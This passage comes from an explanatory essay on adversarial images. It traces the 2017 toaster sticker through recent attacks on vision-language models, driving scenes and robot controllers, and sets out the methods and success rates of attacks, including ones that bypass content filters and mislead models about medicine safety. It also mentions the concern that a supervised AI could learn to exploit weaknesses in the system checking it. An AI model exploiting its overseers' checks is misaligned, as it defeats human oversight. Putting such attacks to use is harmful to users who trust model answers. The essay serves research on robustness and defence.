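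Studies of more visible patterns are more comparable to the sticker. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its labels. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people each. In the first, people saw 48 abstract patterns and, for each, chose between the machine's label and a random one taken from another pattern. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still did better than chance.

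The sixth experiment used the images most like the toaster sticker, 22 photographs with a small patch of adversarial noise near the corner. For every photograph, people chose the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone mentioned the toaster only in their discussion section, where they wrote that the sticker "looks quite like a toaster" and that they suspected people could decipher similar attacks.

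In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found the 88% figure misleading. With 48 labels to choose from, a person counted as agreeing with the machine after matching it on only two of 48 pictures, and about 45% of people guessing at random would have met that standard. On average, people matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The result for the corner patches held up better, with 73% agreement, but people had only two labels to choose from, so chance was 50%.

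How often people agreed with the machine depended heavily on the other labels they could choose from. In the first of five new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that the machine had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Another experiment used pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, and with well-chosen alternatives people agreed with the machine less often than expected by chance.

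That last result is a reason for caution about the sticker, because it shows that an image can fool many networks without looking like its target to people. None of these experiments asked people to choose between "toaster" and other labels that might suit a shiny, rounded, slotted disc, so it is unknown how many would pick "toaster" without a hint. Most people who have said that the sticker resembles a toaster already knew that it was meant to be classified as one.

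Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. Someone can likewise say that the sticker looks like a toaster and still know it is a piece of paper next to a banana, but VGG16 had no label for a thing that only looks like a toaster.

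## Does the picture still describe AI in 2026?

Unlike VGG16, current chatbots run on vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in free text. A chatbot could therefore describe the famous photograph as a banana next to a colourful sticker. Nearly all the recent evidence is about whether somebody could make a new picture that fools a chatbot, not whether the old sticker would.

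### The old sticker

Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2017 sticker on a recent vision-language model. The sticker would probably work poorly, since even in 2017 it fooled a phone app it wasn't designed for only at a larger size. It may also be in a current model's training data, since many articles and textbooks reproduce it. A correct answer might then mean only that the model had recognized a famous picture.

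The nearest thing to a test is in *Don't Lag, RAG*, where Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models whether a picture contained an adversarial patch. Some of the patches were made with Brown and colleagues' method. Their system finds the most similar patches in a database of known attacks and shows them to the model as examples before asking for a yes or no. With these examples, Google's Gemini 2.0 was right 98% of the time and the best open model up to 95%. Without them, a model could miss the patch, as in one case the paper illustrates.

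This is encouraging for anyone building a patch detector, but it doesn't show how a chatbot would describe the banana. A model might notice the sticker and still call the picture a toaster, or miss the sticker and describe the banana correctly.

### Changes that people hardly notice

The closest modern equivalent of the banana may be a photograph of a pizza in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). GPT-4 described the original photograph as a pizza on a metal tray with a cutter. After the researchers altered it, GPT-4 described it as "Three chickens behind a wire fence, likely in a coop." Claude 3.5 also identified chickens, and Google's image search returned "Hen".

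Li, Zhao and colleagues also altered whole pictures in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran a wider test in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), using only long-known techniques. They prepared subtly altered pictures on publicly available models, then showed them to production systems whose inner workings they could not see. In hundreds of attacks across two kinds of test, their success rates on six models ranged from 22% to 100%.

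The two ends of that range come from different tests, so it isn't the spread of a single attack. The 22% comes from a test of identity. The researchers took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one to pass for each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the intended person 22.2% of the time and Grok 4.2 did so 54.4% of the time. All four models in this test usually failed to name the person who was really there, with failure rates from 84% to 96%. Hiding who somebody is was evidently much easier than turning them into a chosen person. (GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people in pictures, so the researchers left them out.)

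The 100% comes from a test of content filters. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. The researchers then altered the photographs so that the software would mistake them for pictures of dolls or teddy bears, and the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, and asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the picture was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of the trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5%, and one of the Gemini models every time.

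One of their medical examples is more worrying than a toaster. Roaccutane, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects. The researchers altered a photograph of it to resemble a prenatal supplement and asked six models whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five said yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the medicine and gave a warning.

The medicine image needed larger changes than most of the others, because the packaging has text on it and these models read text well. The attack failed on every model when the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article. A long answer can also reveal the attack. Grok, shown an altered box of the painkiller Tylenol, wrongly warned that the drug could harm a baby, but its explanation named Roaccutane, which an attentive reader might have found odd.

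This method requires an attacker to alter the picture file itself instead of placing a sticker in the scene. That is easy with a photograph posted online but hard with the live view from a car's camera. Unlike these alterations, the toaster sticker was visible to anybody, but it worked without access to the camera or the file.

### Patches on the road

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make vision-language models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They covered about 1% of each of 992 photographs of driving scenes with a patch, then asked the models to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of the photographs with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers asked for the car's next action instead, the rate for GPT-4o was 37.4%.

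These patches are only loosely related to the toaster sticker. Guo and colleagues made a separate one for each scene and kept its colours close to those of the surface underneath, so people would be less likely to notice it. They also adapted two older patch methods to the same task, and each succeeded less than 2% of the time on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This hints that older patches transfer poorly to newer models. But it is not a fair test of the sticker, because the researchers held the older methods to the same limit on colour changes, and the sticker relies on having no such limit.

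For a physical test, Guo and colleagues printed patches and photographed them in ten real scenes:

| Model | Successes with the patch added digitally | Successes with the patch printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten scenes are too few to give a precise rate, but printing lowered the count for every model. The test also doesn't show that a patch would cause a road accident. It used general-purpose models in place of a car's software, gave them still photographs, and didn't expose any vehicle to a patch.

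Road-sign researchers had already seen a problem with relying on digital tests. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier work had ignored many real-world conditions and could therefore be misleading. They built a test that accounts for the sign's angle, the patch's position and the lighting.

### Patches in front of robots

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on simulated robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Like the toaster sticker, the patch is plainly visible, and the researchers trained a single patch to work across many scenes and positions. It is a square that covers about 5% of the camera picture.

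The researchers trained the patch on one public model, OpenVLA-7B, and tested it on another that they treated as unknown. The simulated robot completed 98.25% of its tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it in view, although the researchers had chosen positions where the patch did not hide any of the objects.

Lu and colleagues tested a square of random noise to check whether any odd square would distract a robot. The picture of a real toaster served as a similar control in the 2017 paper. On OpenVLA-7B itself, the noise lowered the average success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the trained patch lowered it to 0.5%.

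However, success fell to 5.75% in large part because the "unknown" model was similar to the one used to train the patch. It was a retrained version of OpenVLA, so the test was a little like training a patch on VGG16 and testing it on VGG19. On π0, a robot model with a different design and different training data, the same method lowered success only from 92% to 86%.

The evidence from real robots is thin. Lu and colleagues ran a small demonstration with three tasks, and the robot failed every time the patch was present. They noted that a real robot smooths out its movements, which can partly compensate for the model's bad decisions. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposed another way to defend this type of robot model against patches.

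### Would a real attacker bother?

Anish Athalye, whose team made the 3D-printed turtle, objected that a psychedelic sign would arouse suspicion. Brown and colleagues suggested that people might take a patch for art, which may answer this objection. Who is right presumably depends on where the patch is. A swirling disc would attract no attention on a wall of posters, but one in the middle of a stop sign might soon be removed.

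Justin Gilmer, one of the sticker's makers, wrote a 2018 paper with other colleagues called *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that most work on defences had studied abstract games rather than any specific threat, and that researchers should be clearer about what a realistic attacker wants and can do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, draws on the paper to list an attacker's options, which include adding faint noise, rotating a picture, picking a naturally confusing photograph and using a patch.

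This argument supports the warning in "Adversarial Patch" that defending only against faint noise is not enough. But it also means that an attacker with so many options will seldom need a carefully optimized picture, since anyone who can put a patch in front of a robot can also hang a cloth over its camera.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples had mostly remained a "theoretical curiosity", that critics had reasonably asked "so what?", and that simpler methods often achieve the same ends.

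They think this has changed because people now treat these models as authorities. Users ask a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine, whether a medicine is safe or which watch to buy. Anyone who looked at the banana could see that "toaster" was wrong, but someone asking about an ordinary-looking photograph has no such warning. The model gives a confident and sensible answer about a picture they cannot see. Athalye's objection has much less force here because there is no psychedelic sign to arouse suspicion.

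In their shopping example, the researchers gave ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, a page of search results for smart watches. They had replaced one product photo with an altered picture of a watch made of candy. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors.

I find their reason persuasive as an account of why an attacker might now bother, but it is not evidence that attackers do.

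Zhang and colleagues describe attacks of this kind "in the wild" as a future possibility. They also admit that their changes can be visible in high-resolution pictures, although an attacker spreading a false story needs to fool only some of the people who see it. The computer scientist Nicholas Mattei told Communications of the ACM that wider use of AI creates "more and more opportunities for attacks to creep in".

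### Fragile and capable at once

The systems that Zhang and colleagues fooled can check news stories, compare products and answer medical questions, none of which VGG16 could do, but they still have a version of its weakness. Writers who found the toaster reassuring assumed that a machine so easy to fool could not be good enough to matter, and that assumption now looks wrong.

The clearest example comes from Go. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to exploit the Go program KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. Go should have been a hard case for the attackers, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent and KataGo searches through possible moves before it plays.

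The essay uses this result to argue that robustness may continue to lag behind capability. Capability usually means performance on typical inputs, while robustness to attack depends on the worst inputs an attacker can find, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other. Defences can even reduce accuracy. One of the best image classifiers with guaranteed protection in 2022 scored 84% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, a level unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier.

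FAR.AI's main worry is about plans for keeping advanced AI safe, many of which use one AI system to train or check another. If the checking system has adversarial weaknesses, the system it supervises might learn to exploit them, and more capability would then make the problem worse. The researchers estimate a 20% chance that somebody solves the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that somebody solves it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. They describe these numbers as subjective.

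The best reply, which the essay itself raises, is that today's systems may be vulnerable because they are still incompetent in important ways. Greater capability often improves robustness. For example, image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on a large dataset before the main task. KataGo, though strong, struggles with positions that require careful counting. A system that was both general and as able as a person might be naturally robust, even if neither quality is enough alone.

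The results from 2026 don't refute this reply, since its supporters can say that models still aren't general or capable enough. But the results make it harder to expect robustness as a by-product any time soon, because attack techniques from the previous decade still work on systems much more general than those of 2023.

The differences between models also do not show that more capable ones are safer. In the driving test, the patches succeeded on 40.3% of photographs with GPT-4o but on 15.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model. These rates do not rank the models by robustness, because the researchers prepared the patches on other models, and an attack transfers better to some models than to others. A fairer comparison would attack each model with full access to its inner workings, which outsiders do not have for GPT-4o.
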